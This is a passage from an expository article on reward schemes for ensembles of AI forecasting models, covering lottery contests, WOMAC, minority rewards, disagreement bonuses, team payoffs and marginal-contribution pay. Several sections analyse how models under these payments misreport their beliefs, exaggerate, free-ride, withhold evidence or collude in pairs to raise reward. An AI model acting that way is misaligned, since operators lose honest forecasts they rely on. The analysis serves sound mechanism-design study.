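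The drawback is that greater accuracy raises a forecaster's chance of winning only slightly. If three models report 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and the event happens, their chances of the prize are 30%, 33% and 37%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, under mild conditions, no contest in which honest reporting is the best strategy can favour the better forecaster more strongly than this one.

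I-ELF, a version of ELF for many questions, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 1, but slowly. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that the number of questions ELF needs grows in proportion to N log N, while the ordinary contest would need only about log N if everyone were honest. They know of no important competition that has used ELF, and think organisers dislike picking winners partly at random.

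ELF doesn't protect diversity, but it harms it no more than honest reporting does. In the worked case, honest reports would raise the crowd's error from 1.05 back to 1.44. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the simple average can be more accurate when forecasts are exaggerated, but reply that other ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice and can use honest reports. That is a good answer for an operator who has such a method, but it doesn't help with herding, because a model that reads the other forecasts before answering still does best by reporting its revised belief.

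### Scoring against the best of the crowd

Chance in the outcomes causes much of the trouble in an ordinary contest, since it lets a weaker forecaster win by luck. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster that said 0.06 scores far worse than one that said 0.5. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if an organiser could score forecasters against the true probability, honesty would be an equilibrium under fairly broad conditions. Scoring against a less noisy target would also identify the best forecaster more often.

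The true probabilities are unknown, so the WOMAC mechanism (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd) estimates them. To score a forecaster on one question, it finds the peers who did best on the other questions and averages their forecasts for this one. The forecaster's penalty is the squared distance between its forecast and that average. The actual outcomes determine which peers are included in the average but do not enter the penalty directly.

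Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two sets of human forecasts. One came from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions, and the other from a US government forecasting programme, with 304 people and 58 questions. In both, WOMAC scores predicted people's Brier scores on ten held-out questions better than their Brier scores on the original questions did. These data can't show whether people would report honestly under WOMAC, and the researchers don't prove that they would.

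WOMAC has a more basic problem when applied to an ensemble of language models. Its theory assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the truth, so that averaging the best peers' forecasts removes most of the error, but errors that the peers share stay in the average. Suppose nine models make the same mistake and put an event's probability at 0.30, while a tenth has better evidence and correctly reports 0.60. The tenth model's expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.24, and the others' is 0.33. WOMAC instead scores the tenth model against its peers' average of 0.30, which gives it a penalty of 0.09. Each of the other nine is scored against the eight models that made the same mistake, and perhaps the tenth model as well, so its penalty is zero or close to it.

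Srinivasan and colleagues argue that contestants won't simply try to predict each other, because WOMAC selects peers by their accuracy on real outcomes. This keeps weak forecasters from distorting the target, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the strong ones share, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate language models tend to share more of their wrong answers. WOMAC is a promising way to find the best forecaster where errors are mostly independent, as they may be among hundreds of people, but in a small group of similar models it would reward agreement.

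## Bonuses for being right in the minority and for disagreeing

An operator can also reward forecasters for differing from the rest. A minority reward goes to a forecaster who gives a correct answer that most others did not give. A disagreement bonus is added to the accuracy reward and increases with the distance between a forecast and the others' forecasts. Minority rewards produce almost perfect group predictions in one theoretical model, but only because its agents always report what they see. Disagreement bonuses mostly move forecasts further apart without adding evidence, and large ones cause evidence to be lost.

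### Rewarding correct minorities

Mann and Helbing (2017), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, studied how payments affect which evidence a group looks at. In their model, an outcome Y is either +1 or −1 and depends on n independent factors, each of which is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each factor xᵢ has an importance βᵢ, and the outcome is the sign of the weighted sum:

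Y = sign(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ)

Each agent in a large population watches one factor and votes for the outcome that factor indicates, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. This prediction is the sign of the same sum, with each factor's importance replaced by ρᵢ, the share of agents watching it. The group is therefore always right if these shares are proportional to the factors' importance.

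Agents learn by imitating others that earn more. The share of agents watching factor i changes at the rate

ρᵢ × (expected reward for watching factor i − average reward of all agents)

Mann and Helbing compared three payments for a correct vote. The first is a fixed amount. The second is an equal share of a fixed pot, so an agent earns more when fewer others are right. The third is the minority reward, which an agent earns only when fewer than half of the agents are correct.

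Suppose an event happens if at least two of three factors point to it, so each factor is right 75% of the time. If nearly all agents watch the same factor, a fixed payment for being right gives them no reason to switch, because the other factors are right equally often. The group stays at 75% accuracy. If agents are instead rewarded only for being right in the minority, the crowd earns nothing, because its members are all right at the same time and so are never in the minority when they are right. The few agents watching another factor earn the reward in the 25% of cases where the crowded factor is wrong. Others imitate them until no factor has more than half of the agents. Any two factors that agree can then outvote the third, so the group is always right.

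With fewer than ten factors, all three payments gave accuracies above 90%. The differences were much larger with 10,000 factors:

| Payment for a correct vote | Where attention settles | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Almost entirely on the most important factor | About 51% |
| Share of a pot | On the top 10% of factors, in proportion to importance | About 65% |
| Only if fewer than half are correct | On all factors, in proportion to importance | Close to 100% |
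| None (attention spread evenly) | On all factors equally | About 80% |

The 51% is calculated from the model, in which even the most important of 10,000 factors predicts the outcome barely better than a coin toss. The other figures come from the simulations, and a formula explains them. When the problem has many factors, the group is right with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the group's vote and the sum that decides the outcome. Missing most of the factors lowers accuracy more than weighting them badly. Spreading attention evenly across all the factors gives r = 0.87 and an accuracy of 83%, while watching only the top tenth in proportion to importance gives r = 0.52 and 67%.

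The shared pot does badly on large problems because it becomes nearly a fixed payment. When agents watch a thousand different factors, roughly half of the votes are correct on almost every question, so a correct agent's share of the pot hardly varies and the most agents end up watching the strongest factors. Mann and Helbing think the pot closely imitates a prediction market, so they doubt the accuracy of real markets, though many markets instead pay forecasters for moving a price.

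Minority rewards go only to agents who are right when the group is wrong, so they direct attention to evidence that the group has underweighted. In the mathematical supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Mann and Helbing work out what happens if a few agents switch from one factor to another once the attention to each factor matches its importance. Agents still watching the factor that lost attention earn about twice as much as agents watching unaffected factors, and those watching the factor that gained attention earn nothing, so attention moves back. The proof doesn't cover every disturbance, but the simulations reached the same result from two very different starting points.

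Moving the cutoff from 50% to 40% or 60% always lowered accuracy. With a 40% cutoff, for example, nobody earns anything when 45% of agents are correct, even though the group is wrong and needs to change. Minority rewards still beat the other payments even in small groups, with up to ten times as many factors as agents. Some correlation between factors is also harmless, as long as the number of effectively independent factors keeps growing with the size of the problem. But if ten news sites all repeat one agency's report, sending ten models to different sites gives no more information than sending one.

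The payments stop once the group is always right, because there is no correct minority left to reward. Mann and Helbing expect agents to move on to problems that the group hasn't solved. But if models pay for their own searches, they would lose their reason to keep searching on questions the operator still cares about.

A more serious problem is that agents in this model cannot choose how to vote, and chance plays no part in the outcome. Suppose instead that every AI forecaster correctly estimates an event's chance of happening at 80% and can give either answer. If most answer yes, a correct yes is never in the minority and earns nothing, while a no earns the reward 20% of the time. Forecasters therefore switch to no until the vote is evenly split. If more than half answered no, a yes would earn the reward 80% of the time, and some would switch back. The operator therefore learns nothing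 from the vote about an event that every forecaster could have predicted well.

### Paying less for answers that others have given

This problem gets worse when models can see each other's answers. If seven of nine models have answered yes, the tenth can earn a minority reward only by answering no, even if it is 95% sure the answer is yes. Mann derived a milder reward for agents that answer in turn. A correct answer always earns something, but the amount shrinks with each earlier agent that gave the same answer.

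The aim is to make each agent answer as if it had seen only its own evidence. Suppose options A and B start out equally likely, and an agent working alone chooses correctly with probability q, so its odds of being right are Q = q/(1 − q). If *a* earlier agents chose A and *b* chose B, each on its own evidence, each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by Q and each choice of B divides them by Q. The odds that A is correct are therefore Q^(a−b).

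Now consider an agent whose own evidence is evenly balanced. If the earlier answers are to have no influence, it must expect the same payment from either option:

payment for a correct A × P(A) = payment for a correct B × P(B)

The payment for B must therefore be Q^(a−b) times the payment for A. Mann proposes paying 1/Q^a for a correct A and 1/Q^b for a correct B. These discounts cancel the information in the earlier answers, so any private evidence leads the agent to choose the option it supports.

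If q = 2/3, then Q = 2 and the payment halves with each earlier agent that chose the same option. Suppose three agents have chosen A and one has chosen B. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of A, and a correct answer pays 1/8 for A or 1/2 for B. An agent whose own evidence favours neither option expects 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 from answering A and 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 from answering B.

If the agent's own evidence favours B by 2 to 1, it still believes that A is correct with probability 2/3. It answers B anyway, because its expected reward is 0.167 for B and only 0.083 for A. This helps a majority vote because the answer adds the agent's private evidence to the count. But the operator can't treat the answer as the agent's belief, because the agent thinks B is probably wrong.

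The total cost never exceeds 1 + 1/Q + 1/Q² + … = Q/(Q − 1), however many agents take part. This limit is 2 when q = 2/3 and 5.5 when q = 0.55, so harder questions need a larger budget. In return, the majority is as accurate as if no agent had seen another's answer. With 25 agents and q = 2/3, it is right 95.8% of the time.

To set the correct discount, the operator has to know how hard the question is. The next table applies Mann's model to three agents with q = 2/3 who know the discount and respond to it:

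| Payment divided by, for each earlier identical answer | Average accuracy of one agent | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a bonus for copying) | 69% | 69.4% |
| 1 (fixed payment) | 71% | 72.6% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 73.8% |
| 2 (correct discount) | 67% | 74.1% |
| 4 | 60% | 73.2% |
| 8 | 57% | 72.0% |

A discount twice the right size still makes the majority more accurate than a fixed payment does, but a discount four times the right size does not. The gains are small here because three agents have little chance to herd. Mann finds that the gains grow with the size of the group, and that larger groups and easier questions also leave more room for error in the discount. Questions close to a coin toss leave very little room for error. Mann suggests starting with a small discount and raising it gradually.

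The drawback, shown in the middle column, is that the average agent is wrong more often at the correct discount than under a fixed payment. As in a winner-take-all contest, the operator must not drop models for poor individual accuracy.

Mann also assumes that the agents' private evidence is independent, which is a poor assumption for language models. Suppose three copies of one model chose A because they drew the same conclusion from the same article. Their answers amount to one piece of evidence, so the odds for A are only 2 to 1, but a correct A still pays 1/8 while a correct B pays 1. A fourth agent that understands this will answer A only if its own evidence favours A by more than 4 to 1, so the discount can make it answer B even when it believes A is more likely. Models with correlated errors need a smaller discount, and the operator would have to know the correlation as well as the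 difficulty to set it.

### Paying for distance from the others

Mann's scheme is for choices between two options. For probabilities, an operator could simply pay for distance. Suppose a model earns minus its Brier score plus λ times the squared distance between its report r and c, the mean of the other models' reports. From here on, q stands for the probability the model believes. Its expected payment is

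−(r − q)² − q(1 − q) + λ(r − c)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives r − q = λ(r − c), so for λ below 1 the best report is

r = (q − λc)/(1 − λ)

If the model's own estimate is 0.6, the others average 0.7 and λ = 0.2, its best report is (0.6 − 0.14)/0.8 = 0.575. This exaggerates its difference from their average by a quarter.

An operator who knows λ and c can undo the shift by rearranging the formula to q = (1 − λ)r + λc. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.575 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.6, the model's belief. The bonus changed the reported number without adding evidence. If the models report without seeing each other, each uses its own guess of c. The operator doesn't know those guesses, so it can only undo the shift approximately.

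If the models adjust to one another's reports until none can raise its expected reward by changing its own, the bonus doesn't change the ensemble's forecast. For example, two models that estimate probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 and receive a bonus with λ = 0.1 will report 0.45 and 0.95. Their average is still 0.7, but the spread has grown from 0.04 to 0.0625. The average stays the same for any number of models as long as no report reaches 0 or 1. This is because the mean of all the c's equals the mean of all the reports, so the λ terms in the formula for the best report cancel when averaged over all the models. By the ambiguity decomposition, the members' average error rises by exactly as much as the spread.

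Larger bonuses push reports to the ends of the scale, where the operator can no longer recover the beliefs behind them. This table again assumes that the others average 0.7:

| λ | Best report for a belief of 0.6 | Beliefs that become a report of 0 | Beliefs that become a report of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | Only 0 | Only 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.575 | Up to 0.14 | From 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Up to 0.35 | From 0.85 |
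| 0.8 | 0.20 | Up to 0.56 | From 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0 | Up to 0.63 | From 0.73 |

Even at λ = 0.2, the operator can't tell a belief of 0.95 from certainty. At λ = 1, the model reports 0 if its belief is anywhere below the others' average and 1 if it is anywhere above. When λ is greater than 1, the bonus for distance from the average exceeds the accuracy penalty, so even a model that agrees with the others gets a higher reward by reporting 0 or 1.

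When λ is below 1, a model that agrees with the others cannot gain by faking a difference alone, because moving its report by a distance d lowers its expected accuracy score by d² and adds a bonus of only λd². But two models can gain by moving their reports in opposite directions. If both estimate a probability of 0.5 and λ = 0.3, honest reports earn each of them −0.25, while reports of 0.4 and 0.6 earn each an expected −0.248. The average is 0.5 either way, so the operator gives out more reward for the same forecast. In a group of N models, a pair that agrees with the rest can gain in this way once λ exceeds ((N − 1)/N)², which is 0.25 for a group of two and 0.81 for a group of ten.

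The best argument for a disagreement bonus is that it can change which evidence a model looks for. In the earlier example of two sources, right 70% and 65% of the time, models working separately both chose the better one. Suppose one model uses the better source and reports honestly. With λ = 0.3, the other earns slightly more by consulting the weaker source, because two reports from the same source would never differ and so would never earn the bonus. The ensemble then has two pieces of evidence instead of one. But the bonus has to be large enough to make up for the weaker source's lower accuracy, and in this example λ = 0.25 would be too small.

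### Negative correlation learning

Researchers have trained neural networks with this kind of bonus since the 1990s, under the name negative correlation learning. Yong Liu and Xin Yao presented the method in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). Several networks learn to predict a quantity t at the same time. At each step, training adjusts network i to reduce its output fᵢ in proportion to

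(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

where f̄ is the average output of the ensemble. The first bracket pulls the network towards the right answer, and the second pushes it away from the average.

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, explain how λ, the weight on disagreement, affects training. At λ = 0, each network trains as if it were alone. At λ = 1, the network's own output fᵢ cancels out of its training gradient, leaving f̄ − t, the error of the ensemble's average. The networks then train as parts of one large network, and only their average has to be right.

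The average f̄ includes the network's own output, whereas c in the payment above does not. For ten models, λ = 1 in training therefore corresponds to a payment with λ = 0.9. At that strength, a model's best report is whatever brings the ensemble's average to its own belief, so a large disagreement bonus is a team payoff. In the last row of the table, the model with a belief of 0.6 therefore reports 0 to pull the average down from 0.7.

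The method can work well for small networks. Brown and colleagues trained 12 of them to predict a chemical property that affects how the body takes up a drug. The ensemble's squared error was 0.587, compared with 0.769 for networks trained separately. Across their experiments, the error generally fell as λ rose, but at some point close to 1 the networks' internal weights grew out of control and the error rose sharply. They also proved that, for a common class of networks, training has no minimum to reach when λ is N/(N − 1) or higher. The gains were largest for big ensembles of very simple networks. On Boston house prices, bagging and boosting, two standard methods that vary the training examples instead, did significantly better.

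Noisy outcomes are a reason to keep the bonus small. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, show that encouraging diversity gives an ensemble more freedom to fit its training data, including the random part. The best weight on diversity, λ, is strictly below 1 when the data are noisy, and the outcomes of yes/no events are very noisy.

Larger networks have learned to disagree in ways that don't make the ensemble more accurate. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, trained ensembles of image classifiers directly on the ensemble's error, which corresponds to λ = 1. For all eight network designs tested, this joint training gave accuracy 4 to 14 percentage points lower than training the networks separately. An ensemble of five copies of ResNet-18, a standard design, classified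 62.7% of test images correctly after joint training and 68.1% after separate training.

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call learner collusion, in which training shifts some networks' outputs up and others' down. These shifts raise the measured diversity but cancel out in the average, as with the two models that report 0.4 and 0.6. To test this on four prediction tasks, they subtracted a constant from each network's outputs in a way that left the ensemble's prediction unchanged. This removed about half of the diversity. Leaving out a few networks at random also hurt performance far more than it did in separately trained ensembles, because the remaining shifts no longer cancelled out. An ensemble that depended on such shifts would therefore forecast worse as soon as one model was unavailable. The collusion usually appeared only as λ approached 1, so these results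 don't rule out a weaker bonus.

Some evidence suggests that sharing credit works better than rewarding members for differing from the rest. Duell, Fermin and Yao (2006), in *Diversity creation in local search for the evolution of neural network ensembles*, examined the components of a system that evolved ensembles of networks using negative correlation learning and implicit fitness sharing. Negative correlation learning penalizes networks for correlated errors. Fitness sharing divides the credit for each training example among the networks that classify it correctly, much as Mann and Helbing's scheme divides a shared reward. Fitness sharing was necessary, but the system produced equally accurate and diverse ensembles when the networks trained independently, without the correlation penalty.

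A bonus for disagreeing made no measurable difference in the most direct test on language models. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained small language models one after another on simple stories, with a bonus for predicting differently from a randomly chosen earlier model. The ensembles then predicted text from the Simple English Wikipedia. Ensembles trained with three versions of the bonus had average log losses between 7.66 and 7.69, compared with 7.68 for ensembles whose models differed only in their random starting points.

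Yunis points out that this kind of bonus encourages models to disagree even when the others are right. A second approach, closer to a minority reward, gave extra training weight to words that an earlier model had predicted badly. Its two versions scored 7.65 and 7.66, also within the margin of error. These models were tiny and predicted words rather than events, so a bonus might still help larger models that can choose what to read before they forecast.

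## Team payoffs and pay for marginal contribution

A disagreement bonus rewards a model for moving away from the others even when it moves in the wrong direction. A team payoff, which pays every member according to the group's result, rewards a move only if it improves that result. An operator can measure the result by adding up the members' scores, which rewards models for agreeing with each other, or by scoring their average forecast, which rewards them for correcting the average. However, scoring the average gives members that do no work the same reward as the others.

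### Adding up the members' scores

Suppose two models forecast 0.5 and 0.9 and share a reward equal to minus the sum of their Brier scores. If the event happens, the scores sum to 0.26 when both models report honestly and 0.18 when both report 0.7. If it doesn't happen, the sums are 1.06 and 0.98. Agreeing on 0.7 therefore raises their reward by 0.08 whatever happens, and requires no evidence about the event. For any number of models, agreeing on the average forecast raises the reward by the number of models times the variance of their forecasts. Chun and Shachter described this as something a coalition might do against the operator's wishes, but a sum-of-scores payoff makes all the models one coalition from the start.

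The operator also loses the separate forecasts, which it would need for any method that improves on the simple average, such as Douven's learned weights. Any shared forecast between 0.64 and 0.72, not just 0.7, lowers the models' total penalty whichever outcome occurs, so the average can drift without any evidence behind the change.

This payoff encourages models to share evidence, because a model that tells the others what it found raises their scores and so its own reward. Scoring the average forecast also encourages sharing, but doesn't reward agreement for its own sake.

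### Scoring the average forecast

If the reward is minus the Brier score of the average, the two models gain nothing by moving from 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.7. A model can now raise its expected reward only by moving the average closer to its best estimate. Write q for the probability that the model believes after reading the other reports, c for the mean of those reports and N for the number of models. The average equals q if the model reports

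r = Nq − (N − 1)c

Suppose nine models put the chance of the Discord announcement at 0.30, and the tenth has evidence that makes it believe 0.33. Its best report is 0.60, because that moves the average to 0.33. If it believes 0.40, it would have to report 1.3 to move the average that far, so it reports the maximum of 1, which moves the average to 0.37. In a winner-take-all contest, a model with the same belief did best by reporting 0.29, below the other models even though its belief was above theirs. Scoring the average leads the model to move its report in the direction of its evidence, but the operator can't treat that report as its belief.

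Such exaggeration can help even when the models don't see each other's reports. In the earlier example, one source is right 70% of the time and an independent one 65% of the time. If one model reads each source and both sources indicate yes, honest reports of 0.70 and 0.65 average 0.675, although the combined evidence supports 0.81. Models rewarded for the average's score would do best by reporting 0.87 and 0.76 when their sources indicate yes, and 0.13 and 0.24 when they indicate no. The average then matches the probability supported by the combined evidence in all four cases, and the expected Brier score falls from 0.205 to 0.194.

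The same reasoning applies to evidence that everyone has. In the earlier example of ten forecasters who share a common signal, the ideal weight on the private signal is 10/11, and it becomes each forecaster's best choice once the reward depends on the average forecast. But to choose it, the forecasters have to know how many of them there are and how much of their evidence is common. A language model that receives only the question and some search results isn't given either piece of information.

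The payoff works less well when models read each other's reports and still disagree. Suppose three models have beliefs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Each model's expected payoff is highest when the average report equals its own belief, and they settle on reports of 0, 0.8 and 1. The average is then 0.6, the middle model's belief, and the other two can't move it closer to their own because their reports are already at the limits. The variance of the reports is twelve times that of the beliefs, so the operator sees a large disagreement that mostly comes from the models pulling the average in different directions.

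### Free riding

Every member of a team receives the same payment, so a model that repeats the average of the others earns as much as the models that gathered evidence. Suppose each of ten models can acquire an independent signal of a company's earnings, with error variance σ². If all ten do so, their average has error variance σ²/10. If one instead copies the average of the other nine, the error variance is σ²/9, only σ²/90 more.

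A model that pays for its own searches will compare this small loss in accuracy with the cost of searching. If a signal costs the equivalent of 0.02σ² and every member receives the full value of any improvement in the average, seven of the ten will search and the rest will copy. If the members split that value equally, only two will search. An operator can keep seven searching by paying every member the full value, but it then pays out ten times what each improvement is worth.

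The operator can't easily find the free riders by looking at individual accuracy, because a copier that reports the average of nine signals has a much better Brier score or squared error than a model that reports only its own signal.

### What each forecaster adds

A forecaster's marginal contribution is the aggregate's score with the forecaster minus its score without the forecaster. Lower Brier scores are better, so the calculation here is the score without the forecaster minus the score with the forecaster, and a positive number means the forecaster helped.

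Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and three models forecast 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Their average is also 0.7, and its expected Brier score is 0.21.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score alone | Average of the other two | Expected Brier score of that average | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.2125 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.2125 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

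The third model is the least accurate on its own but contributes four times as much as either of the others. Its own estimate might even be the true probability, 0.7. If it were rewarded for the average's score and the other two models reported 0.8, it would report 0.5 to bring the average to 0.7.

A little algebra shows what the payment rewards. Let d be the distance from the others' mean to the model's forecast, and let e be the distance from the others' mean to the outcome. Then

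marginal contribution = 2de/N − d²/N²

The first term is positive when the model departs from the others in the direction of the outcome. The second is a small penalty for the size of the departure. A disagreement bonus, by contrast, rewards d² regardless of direction.

Pay for marginal contribution doesn't reward free riding by reporting the others' mean, because a model that does this has d = 0 and earns nothing. A model's best report is still the same as under a team payoff, because the score without the model doesn't depend on what the model reports, so the scheme produces the same exaggeration.

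Pay for marginal contribution can still reward selective copying. If two models report 0.5 and 0.9 and a third repeats the 0.9, the copied forecast gets twice the weight of the other, and the third model earns a positive payment if 0.9 was the better forecast. That model has added a judgment about which forecast to trust, but no new evidence about the event.

Near-duplicates also earn less in total than they are worth together. Each 0.8 in the table contributes 0.0025, but removing both would leave only the 0.5 and worsen the expected score by 0.04. Aitchison and colleagues found that excluding GPT-5 or Gemini barely hurt their best team because other models could substitute for it, while Grok 4 had no substitute. An operator who dropped every model with a small contribution at once could lose more accuracy than those contributions suggest.

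The payment is also very noisy. In the example, the third model receives −0.05 if the event happens, because its forecast pulled the average down, and +0.15 if it doesn't. It therefore loses on 70% of such questions despite being the most useful member. Its average payment would be two standard errors above zero only after about 340 independent questions like this one.

A team payoff is even noisier because the average's own Brier score varies twice as much. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 in that score would take about 1,340 questions, even if the operator already knew what the team would score without the model. In a larger team, each model's effect on the average shrinks while the noise from chance in the outcomes stays the same. Marginal contribution is less affected by team size because subtracting the score without the model removes most of the noise common to the whole team, and the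 remaining noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the model's effect.

In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen used marginal contribution to weight forecasters rather than pay them. They tested this on forecasts of 104 current events from 1,233 people. Weighting people by their contributions, and leaving out those who had made the crowd worse, produced more accurate forecasts than either the simple average or weights based on individual accuracy. This supports using contribution to choose ensemble members. But Budescu and Chen attribute the gain to finding people who consistently outperformed the crowd, so it may come more from skill than from differences between people's errors.

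Removing a model's forecast to measure its contribution can also understate that contribution when models see each other's answers. Suppose one model finds decisive evidence, and the other nine read its report and adopt its forecast. Removing the first model's forecast leaves the average unchanged, so its measured contribution is zero even though the group relied on it. A model could earn more by withholding its evidence until the others had finished. To avoid this, the operator has to calculate contributions from forecasts made before the models saw each other's, or rerun the group without the model.

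### Shapley values

A forecaster's marginal contribution is how much it improves the aggregate when it joins last. Its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the average improvement it makes when it joins, taken over all possible orders in which the forecasters could join.

If the operator in the example would forecast 0.5 without any models, the full group improves the operator's expected Brier score by 0.04. The model that forecasts 0.5 adds nothing if it joins first, 0.0075 if it joins second and 0.01 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so the model's Shapley value is the average of these three amounts, about 0.006. The same calculation gives each model that forecasts 0.8 about 0.017.

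The Shapley values add up to the full improvement of 0.04, whereas the three marginal contributions add up to only 0.015, so Shapley values are convenient for dividing a fixed budget. But they reverse the ranking, and the model that corrected the others now earns the least. Starting from a forecast other than 0.5 would change all three values by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same. Each model joins first in a third of the orders, and in those it earns credit for its accuracy alone. Shapley values are therefore a compromise between paying for individual accuracy and paying for marginal contribution, and they do less than marginal contributions to protect a model whose only use is correcting the others.

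Marginal contributions are easy to calculate for a small ensemble. Ten models can join in 3,628,800 orders, but these involve only 1,024 different groups, and the operator can score each group's average forecast from the individual forecasts it already has.

### Rewarding members who correct the group

Members of real groups often copy whoever earns more. Wang, Su and colleagues compared three reward schemes for such groups in *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, December 2025). The schemes rewarded "experts", who are accurate themselves, "niche experts", who are accurate where few others are, or "reformers", whose opinions move the group's prediction towards the truth. Only rewarding reformers kept the group accurate when conditions changed and information was noisy.

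Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, give the reformers' payoff as

own opinion × (outcome − group's prediction)

Members with high opinions earn the most if the group's prediction was too low, and members with low opinions earn the most if it was too high. As in Mann and Helbing's model, each member watches one factor and tends to copy better-paid members. In this model, a member forms its opinion by multiplying the factor by its own coefficient, and it occasionally tries a new strategy at random.

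Rewards for individual accuracy again draw everyone to the most predictive factor. The reformers' payoff rewards members for watching a factor as long as the group's errors are still correlated with it. Others copy these members until the errors are uncorrelated with every factor. Every strategy then earns the same, so nobody has a reason to copy anyone and the group stays diverse. For numerical predictions, this lack of correlation with the factors defines the best linear regression, and Wang and colleagues describe the group as performing one without a central planner.

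The formula also suggests why this reward still works when outcomes are noisy or the importance of factors changes. Noise in the outcome that is unrelated to the factors averages out of the payments. If a factor becomes more important, the group's errors become correlated with it again, and watching it starts to earn a reward. Experts who all watch one factor get no such signal about what they are missing.

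For yes/no votes of equal size, the scheme is nearly the same as Mann and Helbing's minority reward, with an added penalty for being wrong when the group is also wrong. It has the same weakness, because the agents in the model don't choose their answers strategically. A language model rewarded this way for probabilities could raise its expected reward by reporting a higher probability than it believed whenever it thought the group's average was too low.

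The reformers' payoff also fails when factors matter only in combination. For example, an event might happen only if exactly one of two equally likely conditions holds, so that neither condition predicts it alone. Wang and colleagues show that no reward can make a single vote solve such a problem when each member's opinion depends linearly on one factor. They instead split the population into groups that vote separately, then take the majority of the groups' verdicts. A member receives the reformers' payoff only when removing or doubling its opinion could change its group's verdict.

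In simulations with about 10,000 agents in 101 groups, this reward produced accuracies of 92% to 97% on four two-factor problems, three of them non-linear. Separate groups with the ordinary reformers' payoff did no better than chance, and neither did a single group with the pivotal payoff, so both parts of the solution were necessary. On a harder six-factor problem, the best accuracy was 57% with two layers of voting, 87% with three and 90% with four.

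The drawback is that members are rarely pivotal. In a group of 25 independent voters who are each right two times in three, a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other 24 split evenly, which happens 3.9% of the time. In a group of 101, it happens about once in 4,500 votes. When there are more layers, a member earns a reward only if it is pivotal at every level, and Wang and colleagues find that populations with more layers learn more slowly. Averaging probabilities largely avoids this problem because every report moves the average a little.

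### Experiments with people

Only a few experiments have compared individual and team pay directly, and they involved people rather than language models. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark places on a map of London, such as the area where most Korean residents live. Participants answered each question twice. On some questions, a star showed them the mean of the group's first answers before they answered again. They earned entry into a prize draw if their own answer was correct (individual pay) or if the mean of the group's final answers was correct (team pay).

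With individual pay, people who saw the star moved towards it, and the group's mean answer got worse. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that the star affected diversity and a 99.6% probability that it affected the group's error. With team pay, they found little evidence of either effect, with probabilities of 73% and 69%, where 50% would mean no evidence in either direction.

This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than it looks, because a clear effect under one pay scheme and an unclear effect under the other don't establish that the two effects differ. When Bazazi and colleagues compared the schemes directly, the probability of a difference was only 76% for diversity and 65% for error. Those comparisons also included questions without the star, where nobody could copy, so they would have understated any effect on copying.

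*Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups* (Deffner, Mezey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where groups of people moved freely through a virtual environment looking for rewards. When the rewards were concentrated in a few places, following successful searchers helped individuals but hurt the group, because fewer people explored. Group-level incentives made people respond less to what others had found and become more selective over time about whom they followed. The task resembles a model's choice between looking for new evidence and reading what another model has already found, although it did not involve forecasting.

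### A fund that pays for contribution

Numerai is a hedge fund that combines stock predictions from outside participants into what it calls the Meta Model, then trades on the result. Participants can stake Numerai's own cryptocurrency on their predictions, and the size of the stake determines a model's weight in the Meta Model. Numerai pays participants more of the currency for good scores and destroys some of their stake for bad ones.

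One of the scores measures what a model adds to the Meta Model. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains that the fund removes the part of a submission that it could have predicted from the Meta Model, then measures how the remainder varies with the actual results. If every quantity is on a standard scale, this comes to

contribution = model's correlation with the results − (its correlation with the Meta Model × the Meta Model's correlation with the results)

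Suppose the Meta Model has a correlation of 0.03 with the results:

| Submission | Correlation with the results | Correlation with the Meta Model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the Meta Model | 0.030 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Equally accurate, nearly a copy | 0.030 | 0.9 | 0.003 |
| Half as accurate, very different | 0.015 | 0.2 | 0.009 |

This resembles the first term of the marginal contribution formula, since it rewards the part of a submission that differs from the combination only if that part also predicts the results. However, it doesn't truly compare the combination with and without the model. Numerai notes that in its cryptocurrency tournament, the Meta Model includes the model being scored, so a model with a large stake is partly compared with itself.

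*True Contribution Details* describes how Numerai tried scoring each participant by recalculating its fund's portfolio without that participant's predictions and comparing the returns. Participants with small stakes always scored close to zero, however good their predictions were, and those with no stake couldn't receive a score at all. Numerai therefore switched to estimating how the portfolio's return would change if a participant's stake changed slightly, which gives identical predictions the same score whatever their stakes.

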